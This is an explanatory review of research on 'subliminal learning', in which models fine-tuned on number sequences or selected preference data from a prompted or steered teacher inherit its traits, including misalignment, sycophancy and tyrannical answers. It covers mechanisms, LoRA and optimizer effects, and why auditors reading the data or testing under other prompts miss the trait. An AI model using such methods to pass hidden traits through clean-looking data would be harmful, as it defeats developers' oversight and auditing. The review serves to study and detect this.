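A student built from Qwen2.5-7B named the cat in 67.7% of answers after training on numbers generated by a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats, up from 2.0% before training. Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same numbers, and the rate rose by at most 0.7 percentage points in any of them. So even closely related models do not reliably respond to the pattern in the numbers.

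### Tokens that rise together

While the teacher vector describes what happens inside the model, Amir Zur and colleagues at Bau Lab started from its outputs. They proposed that particular numbers are entangled with particular animals, meaning that raising the probability of either token also raises the probability of the other.

They attribute this to the hidden state having only thousands of dimensions, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. In a space with *d* dimensions, at most *d* arrows can all be at right angles to one another. In two dimensions, for example, a third arrow must point partly toward or away from at least one of the first two. The rows of the unembedding must overlap in the same way, so moving the hidden state toward "owl" also moves it slightly toward some unrelated tokens.

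On this account, the owl prompt raises the teacher's probability of "owl", and the probability of "087" rises with it. The teacher then writes "087" a little more often, and the student learns to do the same, which makes it more likely to answer "owl".

Zur and colleagues looked for such pairs by giving Qwen2.5-7B a prompt about loving an animal, asking for its favourite animal, and noting which number had the highest probability among the unlikely answers. They then told the model to love that number instead. With "You love the number 23" in the prompt, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The owl's number had a smaller effect, but it still moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers.

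The trick worked for 12 of 18 animals, while fine-tuning on number sequences had worked for 7. Both methods worked for some animals (bear, cat, penguin) and both failed for others (bull, dog, lion). For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in the sequences that Cloud and colleagues had generated with that animal's Qwen teacher than in those from other teachers.

These results show a connection between some numbers and some animals, but not that it comes from the unembedding. A commenter on the forum copy of Bau Lab's post pointed out that nobody had tested this directly. The instruction to love the number 23 passes through every layer before it affects the answer, so the connection could arise in any of them. The commenter suggested comparing the unembedding rows for "owl" and "087", or checking whether "087" gains probability at the position where the model is about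 to write "owl".

Even that comparison is difficult for animals whose names span several tokens. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) notes that the original protocol scores only a name's first token, which may not identify the animal.

Results from a smaller model give a hint that crowding alone is not enough to entangle numbers with animals. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) compares Llama-3.2-1B before and after training to follow instructions. Owls, eagles, wolves and several other animals had entangled numbers only after that training, while cats, dogs, dolphins and elephants had none in either version. The vocabulary is equally crowded in both versions, so something in the instruction training must contribute to the entanglement. The reason may simply be that a sentence like "you love 087" has little effect on the earlier version.

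Zur and colleagues also tried to stop the transfer by forbidding improbable tokens, since entangled numbers usually have low probabilities. When the teacher could write only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano dropped from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens leave almost half the effect unexplained.

### Positions where teachers diverge

Simon Schrodi and colleagues (2025) described the signal differently, by positions in the text, without relying on special pairs of words. Suppose a cat-loving teacher would most likely continue "285, 574, 38" with a 4, and an owl-loving teacher with a 7. The 4 is then a divergence token, meaning that teachers with different traits would predict different tokens at its position. Both teachers would write a comma after the complete number, so a student can't learn from the comma which teacher wrote the list.

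Schrodi and colleagues tested this by changing which positions were masked during training. The student still reads the token at a masked position but isn't trained to predict it, because the training program ignores the prediction error there.

In their summary of the experiment, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report that training on the divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer and masking them weakened it. The researchers who ran the experiment also left entangled tokens out of the training, and Blank and colleagues report that students still acquired the trait.

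This shows that entanglement cannot be the full explanation. If "087" were the only route by which the teacher's preference for owls reached the student, students that never learned to predict "087" should not have come to like owls. Entangled tokens could still add to the effect when they are present, and the drop from 60% to 28% suggests that rare tokens of some kind do. Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why a 4 in place of a 7 should lead a student to prefer cats. Explaining that requires something like the teacher vector, which changes both the digits and the favourite animal.

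### How weak evidence adds up

Both descriptions rest on small differences in probability. A simple score puts a number on them. For a query *q* and a response *r*, it is

score = log P(*r* given trait prompt and *q*) − log P(*r* given *q*)

A positive score means the trait prompt makes the response more likely. Because the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each token contributes a small amount to the score. Scores computed with natural logarithms are in nats, and a score of 1 nat means the response is about 2.7 times as likely with the trait prompt as without it.

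For example, suppose a trait raises the probability of one digit from 0.30 to 0.33 at every position and lowers the probabilities of the other tokens so that the total stays at 1.

| Next token | Without the trait | With the trait | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| the favoured digit | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.0953 |
| any other token | 0.70 | 0.67 | −0.0438 |

The teacher writes the favoured digit 33% of the time, so the average score of a token in its text is

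0.33 × 0.0953 − 0.67 × 0.0438 ≈ 0.0021

Each token thus provides about 0.002 nats of evidence for the trait. The total for a 30-token reply averages 0.06 nats, but random variation is so much larger that more than four replies in ten will count as evidence against the trait. The average total grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the typical random error grows only with the square root of that number. Over 100,000 tokens, the evidence comes to about 210 nats, give or take 21. Anyone who knew both sets of probabilities could then tell that the trait was present with almost no chance of error.

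Someone reading the numbers doesn't know those probabilities, so a digit that appears 33% of the time looks unremarkable even if it should have appeared 30% of the time. A dataset can therefore seem clean to a reader and still contain plenty of evidence that a copy of the model that wrote it could use, so an auditor with access to that model may be able to recover the prompt from the data.

The average in the example came out positive, and this is no accident. Liu and colleagues prove that it can never be negative when the responses come from the model with the trait prompt. For a single neutral prompt, the average score is

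Σ P(*r* given trait prompt and *q*) × log [ P(*r* given trait prompt and *q*) / P(*r* given neutral prompt and *q*) ]

summed over all possible responses. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. So if the trait prompt changes the teacher's probabilities at all, the unfiltered data will on average favour that prompt, whatever the trait is and however meaningless the text.

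In a real case, the evidence was much stronger than 0.002 nats. Blank and colleagues found that restoring the cat prompt made the numbers written by a cat-loving Qwen teacher more predictable by 0.141 nats per token. Adding only the teacher vector, at the marker that opens the reply, recovered 0.045 nats, about a third of that gain. The baseline had no system prompt, so part of the 0.141 may be an effect that any prompt of that form would have. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the evidence about cats.

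Real evidence is also less evenly spread across tokens than in the example. Liu and colleagues computed the score token by token for about 7,300 number sequences from a Qwen teacher prompted to love owls, comparing reworded owl prompts with several neutral ones. Ignoring signs, the five largest contributions in each sequence made up 67% of the total, and 71% for a teacher prompted to be malicious. The sequences are about 40 tokens long, so five tokens are roughly an eighth of each sequence.

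Liu and colleagues think this explains why so few divergence tokens matter. The explanation fits, but large contributions and divergence tokens don't always occur together. A prompt can sharply change a token's probability without changing which token comes first, and a tiny change can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

### Prompts as directions in a table of probabilities

In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) use the same score to explain how a prompt's effect on unrelated text can be connected to its effect on behaviour. Imagine a table with a row for every system prompt *s* and a column for every pair of query *q* and response *r*. Each cell holds the log probability of that response under that prompt. They propose that a short list of numbers for each row and another for each column are enough to reconstruct the table approximately:

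log P(*r* given *s* and *q*) ≈ *ψ*(*s*) · *φ*(*q*, *r*)

They call this log-linearity. If it holds, the score of a response is approximately

[ *ψ*(trait prompt) − *ψ*(no prompt) ] · *φ*(*q*, *r*)

The bracket is a direction for the trait that does not depend on the response. A list of numbers and a sentence about owls can both have a positive score because both lie partly along that direction. The direction resembles the teacher vector, but *ψ* comes from the model's output probabilities rather than its activations, so estimating it doesn't require looking inside the model.

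Liu and colleagues tested whether such tables are this simple. For four models and two traits, three numbers per row and column captured at least 99.3% of the variation in the table, measured as the sum of squares. Most of that is because some responses are more likely than others under any prompt. After they subtracted each response's average under the neutral prompts, three numbers per row and column captured 72.5% to 90.3% of what remained. Their tables had only 10 or 14 rows, which also limits how complicated the pattern could be. The approximation looks good, but these tests are too small to show that it would hold for a wide variety of prompts.

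### Ordinary data with a high score

If a response's score determines whether it moves the student toward a trait, the teacher doesn't need to write the data. Some responses in an ordinary dataset will by chance score higher for the trait than others, and training a student on those should move it toward the trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on a public preference dataset, in which each query has a preferred and a rejected response. They compared the scores of the two responses and kept the pairs in which the trait prompt most increased the model's preference for the response labeled as preferred. For the animal experiments, they first removed every example that mentioned the target animal.

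They trained students on the selected pairs with DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Then they asked ten questions unrelated to animals, such as how to budget, and counted the answers that mentioned the target animal. When teacher and student were both the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, many students mentioned the animal almost as often as the base model did with the trait prompt. Without the prompt, the base model hardly ever mentioned it. While explaining a household budget, one student warned of "little elephant friends" in the bushes, meaning large unexpected bills.

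The method also worked for broader traits. Students learned to answer in languages that the researchers had filtered out of the data. In another test, a small model given a prompt about an evil ruler selected the training data for three larger models. When asked about ruling a kingdom, the larger models gave tyrannical answers about as often as, or more often than, the same models did when given the prompt instead of the training. The trained models' rates are the highest reached at any point during training, so they overstate how a typical student would behave.

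Unlike the number sequences, this data also affected students built from a different model than the teacher, though usually less. In one comparison, an OLMo student mentioned the target animal in 29.9% of answers when an OLMo teacher had selected the data and in 3.2% when a Qwen teacher had. Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest that different models represent the relationships between meaningful sentences more similarly than those between random numbers.

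Another, simpler possibility is that students learn partly from the meaning of the text. The filter removed mentions of the animal but not of related subjects, so a selection for owls might contain more about birds or forests than a random sample does. This would also explain why the data works across models. The test also differs from the owl experiment because the prompt told the teacher to bring up the animal in everything it wrote, and the researchers counted mentions of the animal rather than choices of a favourite.

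Liu and colleagues ran a version of the test with number sequences, which are much less likely to contain leftover meaning. They took sequences from a *cat*-loving Qwen teacher and sorted them by how much an owl prompt raised their probability compared with prompts about cats, dogs, tigers and whales. They then divided the sorted sequences into six groups of 10,000 and trained one student on each. The students trained on the two highest-scoring groups mentioned owls in about 16% of their answers. The other four did so in less than 1%, compared with 1.1% for the base model.

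The same test on Llama gave 8.7% for the top group, 2.9% for the second and little for the rest. The exact rates are uncertain because each group had only one training run. But the difference between groups on Qwen is large, even though all six came from the same teacher with the same prompt. So knowing which prompt produced a dataset is not enough to predict which preference a student will learn from a subset of it.

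## How fine-tuning writes the trait into the student

While a student trains on number sequences, it answers no questions about animals, and every correction to its weights comes from an error in predicting the teacher's digits. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how these corrections can still make the student more like the teacher in ways unrelated to numbers, provided both models start from the same weights.

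### One small step

In the simplest case, a model computes a single output *f* from its weights θ. Both models start from the weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount *D*. If the change is small enough, the output moves in proportion to it:

*f*(θ₀ + *D*) ≈ *f*(θ₀) + *JD*

*J* lists how strongly the output responds to each weight, and *JD* multiplies each response by the corresponding change and adds up the results. The student still has the weights θ₀ when it starts training on the teacher's output. If the error is half the squared difference between the two outputs, its gradient at θ₀ is −*J*ᵀ*JD*, where *J*ᵀ is *J* written as a column. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the student's weights change by

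step = η *J*ᵀ*JD*

where η is the learning rate, a setting that scales every step. The inner product of this step with *D* shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

*D* · step = η (*JD*)²

Because a square can't be negative, a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers, even if the teacher's change came from training on owls.

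For example, suppose a model has two weights, with *J* = (1, 2) and *D* = (0.1, 0). The teacher's output rises by 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 = 0.1, so the student's step points along 0.1 × (1, 2) = (0.1, 0.2). The inner product of this vector with *D* is 0.01, and dividing by their lengths, 0.224 and 0.1, gives a cosine of about 0.45. A cosine of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 a right angle. The student's first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's, but its second weight moves twice as far as its first because the output is twice as sensitive to it. The teacher's second weight never changed, but the student's training has no information about which weight the teacher changed.

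Suppose the teacher's change, *D*, came from one small gradient step that made "owl" a more likely answer. *D* then points in the direction that raises the probability of "owl" fastest. Any small step with a positive inner product with *D* also raises that probability, even if the step was meant to correct the student's prediction of a digit.

Language models output many probabilities and use a different measure of error, which puts another matrix between *J*ᵀ and *J*. The inner product still can't be negative on average over everything the teacher would write, though a filter that removes some replies could in principle make that average negative.

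The theorem best fits an experiment on a small image classifier, which Blank and colleagues recount and extend. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs that played no part in the classification. A student trained only on those three outputs classified more than half of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The effect appeared even after a single step of plain gradient descent.

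### What the theorem leaves out

The owl teacher has the same weights as the student, because its preference comes from a prompt. *D* is therefore zero, and the formula predicts no step, even though the prompt changes the teacher's outputs.

One possible repair is to imagine a weight change that would alter the number sequences as the prompt does. The student's step has a positive inner product with any such change. But many weight changes could produce the same digits, and some of them wouldn't affect the model's output about owls. The theorem doesn't determine which of these changes the student will end up with.

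The proof also gives only the sign of the movement. In a model with billions of weights, the cosine could be positive but far smaller than 0.45. The proof covers one small step of plain gradient descent, whereas most of the experiments take many steps with Adam, an optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately.

### From the teacher vector to the student vector

The prompt changes the teacher's activations but not its weights, so the same algebra can start from the activations. If the prompt shifts them by *v*, it changes the outputs by about *Kv*, where the matrix *K* describes how the outputs respond to the activations. The gradient of the student's error with respect to its own activations is then −*K*ᵀ*Kv*, and a step against this gradient has a nonnegative inner product with *v*. Training therefore pushes the student's activations toward the teacher vector.

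Blank and colleagues give a similar but less formal explanation, which they call preliminary. They computed the gradient at the marker that opens the reply, averaged over 1,024 prompts, once for numbers from a cat-loving teacher and once for numbers from an unprompted one. The difference between the two gradients, which reflects what is specific to the cat data, had a consistent but small component along the teacher vector.

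A small push can add up if it always goes the same way. To follow it, the researchers computed the average shift in the student's activations at regular points during training:

*v*(student) = average over *x* of [ *h*(student, *x*) − *h*(base model, *x*) ]

Here *x* is a number query, and both models see the same neutral system prompt. The student vector is this shift at the end of training. The shift's cosine similarity with the teacher vector rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps, but not in students of an unprompted teacher.

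Two tests examined whether the student vector affects behaviour. In the steering test, Blank and colleagues added the vector to the base model's activations, and the model named the cat much more often without any fine-tuning. In the replacement test, they took the fine-tuned student and changed only its component along the vector back to the value it has in the base model:

*h*(new) = *h*(student) + [ *u* · *h*(base model) − *u* · *h*(student) ] *u*

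where *u* is the student vector scaled to length 1. If the component is 2 in the base model and 5 in the student, the test sets it to 2. Deleting the component would set it to 0, which might disturb the model for reasons unrelated to cats.

The replacement removed more than half of the student's preference for cats, but not all. With Qwen, steering also failed to reproduce the full preference. In another set-up, where the teacher had acquired its preference by fine-tuning, steering reproduced 58% of the student's preference and removing the student vector eliminated over 80%. Blank and colleagues therefore don't claim that the vector explains the whole preference. Some of the unexplained part may arise because fine-tuning changes weights, which can shift the activations differently for each input, whereas a steering vector adds the same shift to every input.

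In another series of experiments, Blank and colleagues replaced the prompt with a steering vector, had the steered model write number sequences, and trained students on them. Some vectors came from prompts, such as one asking for pirate speech, and others were random. Within 1,000 steps, every student's activations had shifted toward its teacher's vector with a cosine above 0.5, even when the vector was random. But a student's conversation changed only when steering the base model with the same vector could also change its conversation. An auditor who sees no change in behaviour therefore can't conclude that the data had no effect on the student.

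Blank and colleagues found a limit to the steering account. In the digit-recognition experiment, they let the student change only the constants that each layer adds, which is the closest equivalent to learning a steering vector, and its accuracy stayed near 10%. The steering account covers prompted language models, which the theorem doesn't, but it doesn't explain the small classifier, which fits the theorem well.

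### The role of the optimizer

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. If one weight has a gradient of 100 and another a gradient of 0.01, the first moves 10,000 times as far. Adam divides by the usual size of each weight's gradient:

change in weight *i* = −η *m*ᵢ / (√*s*ᵢ + ε)

where *m*ᵢ is a running average of the gradient, *s*ᵢ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With Adam, the two weights would move about equally far if their gradients stayed constant.

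In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students came to prefer cats when trained with Adam but not when trained with SGD. The difference remained when they raised SGD's learning rate until both optimizers reached a similar training loss, so a worse fit to the numbers does not explain it. They traced SGD's failure to transmit the preference to a small fraction of the LoRA parameters whose gradients were so large that they obscured the weak signal along the teacher vector.

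Blank and colleagues recorded the scaling that Adam gave each parameter and reused simplified versions of it with SGD. The preference appeared even when they froze the 10% of parameters that Adam had slowed down most and gave all the others the same scaling. The student can apparently acquire the preference without Adam's fine adjustments, as long as something keeps a few parameters from dominating the training. The researchers say they have no principled explanation for this.

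The theorem guarantees movement toward the teacher only under plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the update to each weight, which can move the student away from the teacher. For example, with *J* = (1, 2) and *D* = (−0.3, 0.2), plain gradient descent steps along (0.1, 0.2), whose inner product with *D* is +0.01. Adam's first step has the same size for both weights, so it points along (1, 1) and its inner product with *D* is negative.

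Todd Nief and colleagues, however, report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that training with SGD or Muon, a newer optimizer, passed on preferences from prompted Qwen teachers about as well as training with Adam did. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce the SGD result in the same setting and could not.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, also achieved transfer with SGD, using steered teachers and searching for suitable settings. Their learning rate for Qwen was 0.3, compared with 0.0002 for Adam, and another model needed 1. Two groups have now reported transfer without Adam, and a failed replication can't rule out that some setting works. SGD can probably pass on a trait, but in a narrower range of settings, which nobody has mapped yet.

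### LoRA rank and full fine-tuning

The larger dispute is about which weights the student trains. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students at many LoRA ranks, each on 10,000 number sequences with a learning rate of 0.0002. The figures below are percentages of answers that mention the target animal.

| Animal | Base model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
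| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 29.3 |

The preference for each animal is strongest at a middle LoRA rank and weaker at lower and higher ranks, but the peak rank differs between animals. With full fine-tuning, the preference didn't appear. Nief and colleagues suggest that there is more than one way for a student to match the teacher's digits, and that training produces a solution that also carries the preference only at some ranks. This is why they call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA.

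The steering account does not easily explain the weak results at low ranks. Adding one direction is about the simplest change a model can learn, so a low rank should be enough.

Lawrence Feng examined this puzzle in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (2026). The best learning rate for LoRA can depend on the rank. Nief and colleagues set α equal to *r*, which keeps LoRA's scaling factor α/*r* at 1. With this setting, lower ranks need larger learning rates, so comparing ranks at a single learning rate puts some of them at a disadvantage.

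Feng first reproduced the rise and fall at a learning rate of 0.0002, using the cat data that Blank and colleagues had released. He then chose the best learning rate for each rank, discarding students whose writing had become incoherent. Low-rank students now acquired the preference, but students trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning stayed at the base model's level at every learning rate he tried.

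With 250,000 examples, students at every LoRA rank acquired preferences for owls and dogs, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples. High-rank students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 examples did worse than those trained twice on 25,800 examples, although they processed almost eight times as many examples in total. Feng concludes that high-rank students needed more varied sequences rather than more training steps.

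Divergence tokens offer a partial explanation. Many different changes to a model could account for the digits at a few of these tokens, but fewer could account for the digits at thousands, so each additional token the student sees helps narrow the possible changes to the teacher's trait. Feng notes that this doesn't explain why low ranks need so much less data. One untested possibility is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn many separate facts about digits, which makes it more likely to learn a single shift that explains all of them.

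A flaw in the released data may have worsened the results of full fine-tuning. Feng found that Blank and colleagues had used the same random seed for all of their roughly 30,000 requests. As a result, the first number in each reply varied about as much as a uniform draw from 100 numbers, instead of nearly 800.

Feng's best rates are also slightly inflated, because he picked the learning rate at each rank by its result and each point averages only about three training runs. This hardly matters for the main conclusion, since the effect is absent with little data and clear with a lot of it. Full fine-tuning can also produce the effect, so "LoRA artifact" is too strong a name, although Nief and colleagues' curve is correct for the one learning rate and dataset size it describes. Developers can't rely on fine-tuning all the weights for protection when the synthetic dataset is large.

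How rank affects transfer also depends on the training method. When Feng used DPO on ordinary preference pairs selected for an owl prompt, as Aden-Ali and colleagues had done, higher ranks made the student mention owls *more* often in open-ended answers. The pattern didn't hold when he asked for a favourite animal in one word, and he has no explanation for the reversal.

In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, on 500,000 examples, the student almost never named the cat for the first thousand steps, then quite suddenly began to. But the probability it gave to "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start. Feng's sampling settings excluded unlikely tokens, so the trait couldn't show in the answers until "cat" was likely enough to be sampled. An auditor who only counted answers during those first thousand steps could have missed the preference.

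### Steered teachers

Morgulis and Hewitt strengthened the teacher's signal instead of adding data. They trained a vector to make the model give a chosen answer, such as "owl", to questions about its favourite animal. They then added the vector to the activations in nearly every layer while the model wrote number sequences, using the greatest strength at which it still followed the instructions. Students trained on 10,000 of these sequences acquired animal preferences in all four models tested, including a Llama and a Phi model. When a prompt gave the teacher its preference instead, the effect on students was clear in only one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B.

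The preferences also passed from steered teachers to students under full fine-tuning. So 10,000 examples can be enough without LoRA if the signal is strong, though this doesn't show that an ordinary prompt produces such a signal. Blank and colleagues report similar evidence in an appendix. Under full fine-tuning, they found no transfer from prompted teachers, but students of steered teachers shifted toward the teacher's vector, with cosines above 0.3, and took on some of its style. They had also generated ten times as many sequences for the steered-teacher experiments, so the stronger signal and the extra data may both have helped.

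Morgulis and Hewitt went beyond single words and tried to pass on whole statements, such as "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple". The students gave these statements a higher probability than before, but still a low one. The increase is evidence of a shift inside the model, but much weaker evidence that the student would ever make such a statement.

In their most informative experiment, they varied the layer at which they began steering the teacher, trained a student on each set of numbers, and compared the student's shift with the steering vector at each layer. When steering began at a later layer, the student's shift also matched the vector best at a later layer. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations, the student's activations generally moved in the opposite direction.

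So the numbers contain information about the direction of the teacher's shift and the layers where it was applied. This is hard to explain if students learn only a few associations between numbers and animal names. However, the evidence covers only steering at a fixed set of layers, and a prompt can affect different layers in different ways.

### Students that resist

When a student doesn't acquire the teacher's preference, either the data lacks the necessary information or the training fails to turn it into behaviour. Nathan Hu and colleagues try to separate these possibilities in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Two Llama models barely changed after standard training on numbers generated by teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, even at the best of several learning rates. But when the researchers searched for the prompt that best explained the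 same numbers, they found prompts naming the animal. The data therefore contained the information, so the failure had to come from the student's training.

Since the teacher's preference came from a system prompt, Hu and colleagues reasoned that the student might learn it more easily if its training resembled learning a prompt. In one experiment, they added 16 meaningless tokens (random ones or emojis) to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. They thought fine-tuning might store the teacher's instruction in the model's representation of these tokens, as it seems to do with the fixed parts of a conversation. In another experiment, they trained only the embedding matrix, which turns each input token into its first list of activations.

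Both changes strengthened the preferences, and both produced them in the Llama models. Training only the unembedding, a matrix of the same size at the other end of the model, had no comparable effect. The number of trainable weights therefore can't explain the result, but their position in the network might. The embedding experiment also weakens the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA, because it trained a whole matrix with no limit on rank.

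These experiments show that a model that resists a hidden preference under one training recipe won't necessarily resist it under another. A dataset that did nothing to one student might affect another copy of the same model trained differently. The experiments don't show that Llama models readily pick up hidden preferences in practice, because developers seldom train only the embeddings or add meaningless tokens to a prompt, and the tokens also had to be present when the researchers tested the student.

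### Why the base model matters

The theorem's guarantee does not hold when the two models start from different weights. In the example, the teacher had *J* = (1, 2) and *D* = (0.1, 0), and its output rose by 0.1. Suppose a student with different starting weights has *J* = (−1, 2). Training moves its weights along 0.1 × (−1, 2) = (−0.1, 0.2). The inner product of this step with *D* is −0.01, so the student moves away from the teacher. This calculation also assumes that the two models initially gave the same output and that their weights correspond one to one, neither of which is true of unrelated language models.

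Steering vectors lead to the same conclusion. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo with its own trait vectors made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen teachers. Training OLMo on those numbers should therefore not push it toward the trait.

Blank and colleagues also used each of the two models as the teacher for a student trained from the other. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the target animal, with the base model's rate in brackets.

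| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 1.2 (2.0) | 5.2 (10.1) | 2.6 (8.4) |
| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.7 (1.5) | 13.2 (11.9) | 6.2 (11.3) |

No student clearly acquired its teacher's preference. Several named their teacher's preferred animal less often after training than before, but training on numbers of any kind may have caused that, since the comparison doesn't include students trained on numbers from unprompted teachers.

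The pattern can also carry over between models that aren't identical. Blank and colleagues repeated the prediction test on two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length. Each version's vectors helped it predict the other's text, including the number sequences, although they helped less with the other's numbers than with its own. Blank and colleagues didn't train either version on the other's data, so the result suggests but doesn't demonstrate that a trait could pass between them. The result is consistent with the transfer that Cloud and colleagues saw between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial weights.

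Unlike numbers, ordinary text can pass a trait between unrelated models. Hu and colleagues had a small OLMo model score 740,000 preference pairs by how well they fitted a prompt for sycophancy or for misalignment, and kept the top 25,000. DPO on these pairs increased the target trait in all five student models, four of which were unrelated to the scoring model. Random pairs from the same collection had less effect. This extends an earlier finding by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selected preference data can affect students built from other models.

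Text from a biased teacher can also carry the bias between models. The transfer with broad queries that Hu and colleagues cite comes from Draganov and colleagues (2026), who also transferred changes in sentiment about political figures. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), an earlier post from the London AI safety research programme LASR Labs, describes very similar experiments in which normal-looking text transferred positive sentiment about Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan from one model family to another. The two sets of experiments are so alike that they probably shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

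The LASR Labs researchers say that their method isn't strictly subliminal, because answers to open-ended questions can keep associations with the target even after filtering. Almost any model would relate a fond remark about cathedrals to Catholicism, whereas only one model relates an excess of 7s to cats. Each such remark might move a student only slightly toward the target, but it would move different models the same way, and thousands of them could add up. Their students also sometimes missed the target. Some that trained on text favourable to Stalin came to like Lenin instead, as one would expect if they were learning from the text's meaning.

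## What the student inherits, and where it sits

After training on number sequences, the same student can name the wolf in half of its answers under one system prompt and hardly more often than before training under another. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students under three system prompts and then tested them under all three. The prompts were Qwen's default ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant."), the same text with ChatGPT and OpenAI in place of Qwen and Alibaba Cloud, and an empty prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that mention a wolf at LoRA rank 32. The base model mentions one in 8.9% of answers.

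| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |

The 12.9% in the first row is probably just how often Qwen mentions wolves when its system prompt is empty, which would mean the preference has vanished altogether. This is an inference, because Nief and colleagues give only one baseline. But students trained under the ChatGPT prompt score 13.0% in the same test, and the students in the first row score between 10.7% and 13.1% at every LoRA rank.

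Transfer can also fail when the training and test prompts match. Students trained and tested under the ChatGPT prompt showed no preference for cats or owls at any rank.

### A preference attached to the word "Qwen"

A program can apply a LoRA adapter at some tokens and skip it at others while the model runs. Nief and colleagues applied it only at the "Qwen" tokens in the default system prompt and recovered most of the students' preferences for cats and eagles. When they applied it everywhere except at those tokens, little of the preference remained. (Parts of an adapter can interfere with one another, so the second test alone wouldn't prove that the other positions contain nothing.)

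In each transformer layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. The adapter's changes to the feed-forward networks in the first half of the layers were enough to produce the preference, again when applied only at the "Qwen" tokens. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi and colleagues, similarly reports that early layers are critical and that fine-tuning a single early layer can be enough.

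Nief and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may add the animal preference to what the model retrieves about "Qwen", a name that appears in every training example. When a model processes a name, its early feed-forward networks add information about the named thing to the residual stream, and later tokens can retrieve it through attention. To test this explanation, they copied the feed-forward outputs from a student into an unmodified model running under the ChatGPT prompt, and the preference appeared there too. Copying worked at many token positions but failed at the last token before the reply, as one would expect if the signal has to reach later tokens through attention.

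But a name isn't essential, because some students trained with an empty system prompt still acquired preferences for owls and wolves. In these students, the adapter had its effect at the markers between conversation turns. When the researchers trained students without these markers, the effect disappeared. The meaningless tokens that Hu and colleagues added to the system prompt probably worked the same way.

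It is hard to predict which fixed text works best. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and testing raised the highest wolf rate from 50.4% to 75.8% but removed the preference for cats. A paragraph of nonsense about ceiling fans and umbrellas did not raise the wolf rate, but it gave eagle rates of up to 46.2% and worked about as well as the Qwen prompt for owls.

Nief and colleagues also looked at which part of the adapter's matrix mattered. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms, ordered by size:

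*BA* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input lies along one direction, *v*, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, *u*, to the output, scaled by the singular value σ. At ranks below 64, the first term of each matrix alone recovered most of the preference. This agrees with Blank and colleagues' finding that much of the student's change amounts to a single vector, since something added at "Qwen" can reach every later token through attention. But the singular values don't drop sharply after the first, so an auditor couldn't tell from their sizes that the first term matters most.

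An auditor therefore has to test the student with the system prompt and conversation format used in its fine-tuning. Finding no preference under a different prompt is weak evidence that the student lacks one.

### Loving cats and hating them

Nearly all the teachers so far were prompted to love something, so their students might have inherited only the concept of that thing. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Saraswathy Amjith and colleagues tested this by adding teachers prompted to hate the same thing or merely to think about it. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts text and images, and trained each student with rank-8 LoRA on 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers. They then asked the cat students which animal they loved and which they hated.

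| Model | Names a cat as loved | Names a cat as hated |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8% | 0% |
| Students of cat-loving teachers | 42% | 0% |
| Students of cat-hating teachers | 39% | 20% |

Students of the cat-hating teacher came to name cats as loved almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher did. They also named a cat as hated in 20% of their answers on average, but one of the three students did so in 60% of its answers and the other two almost never did.

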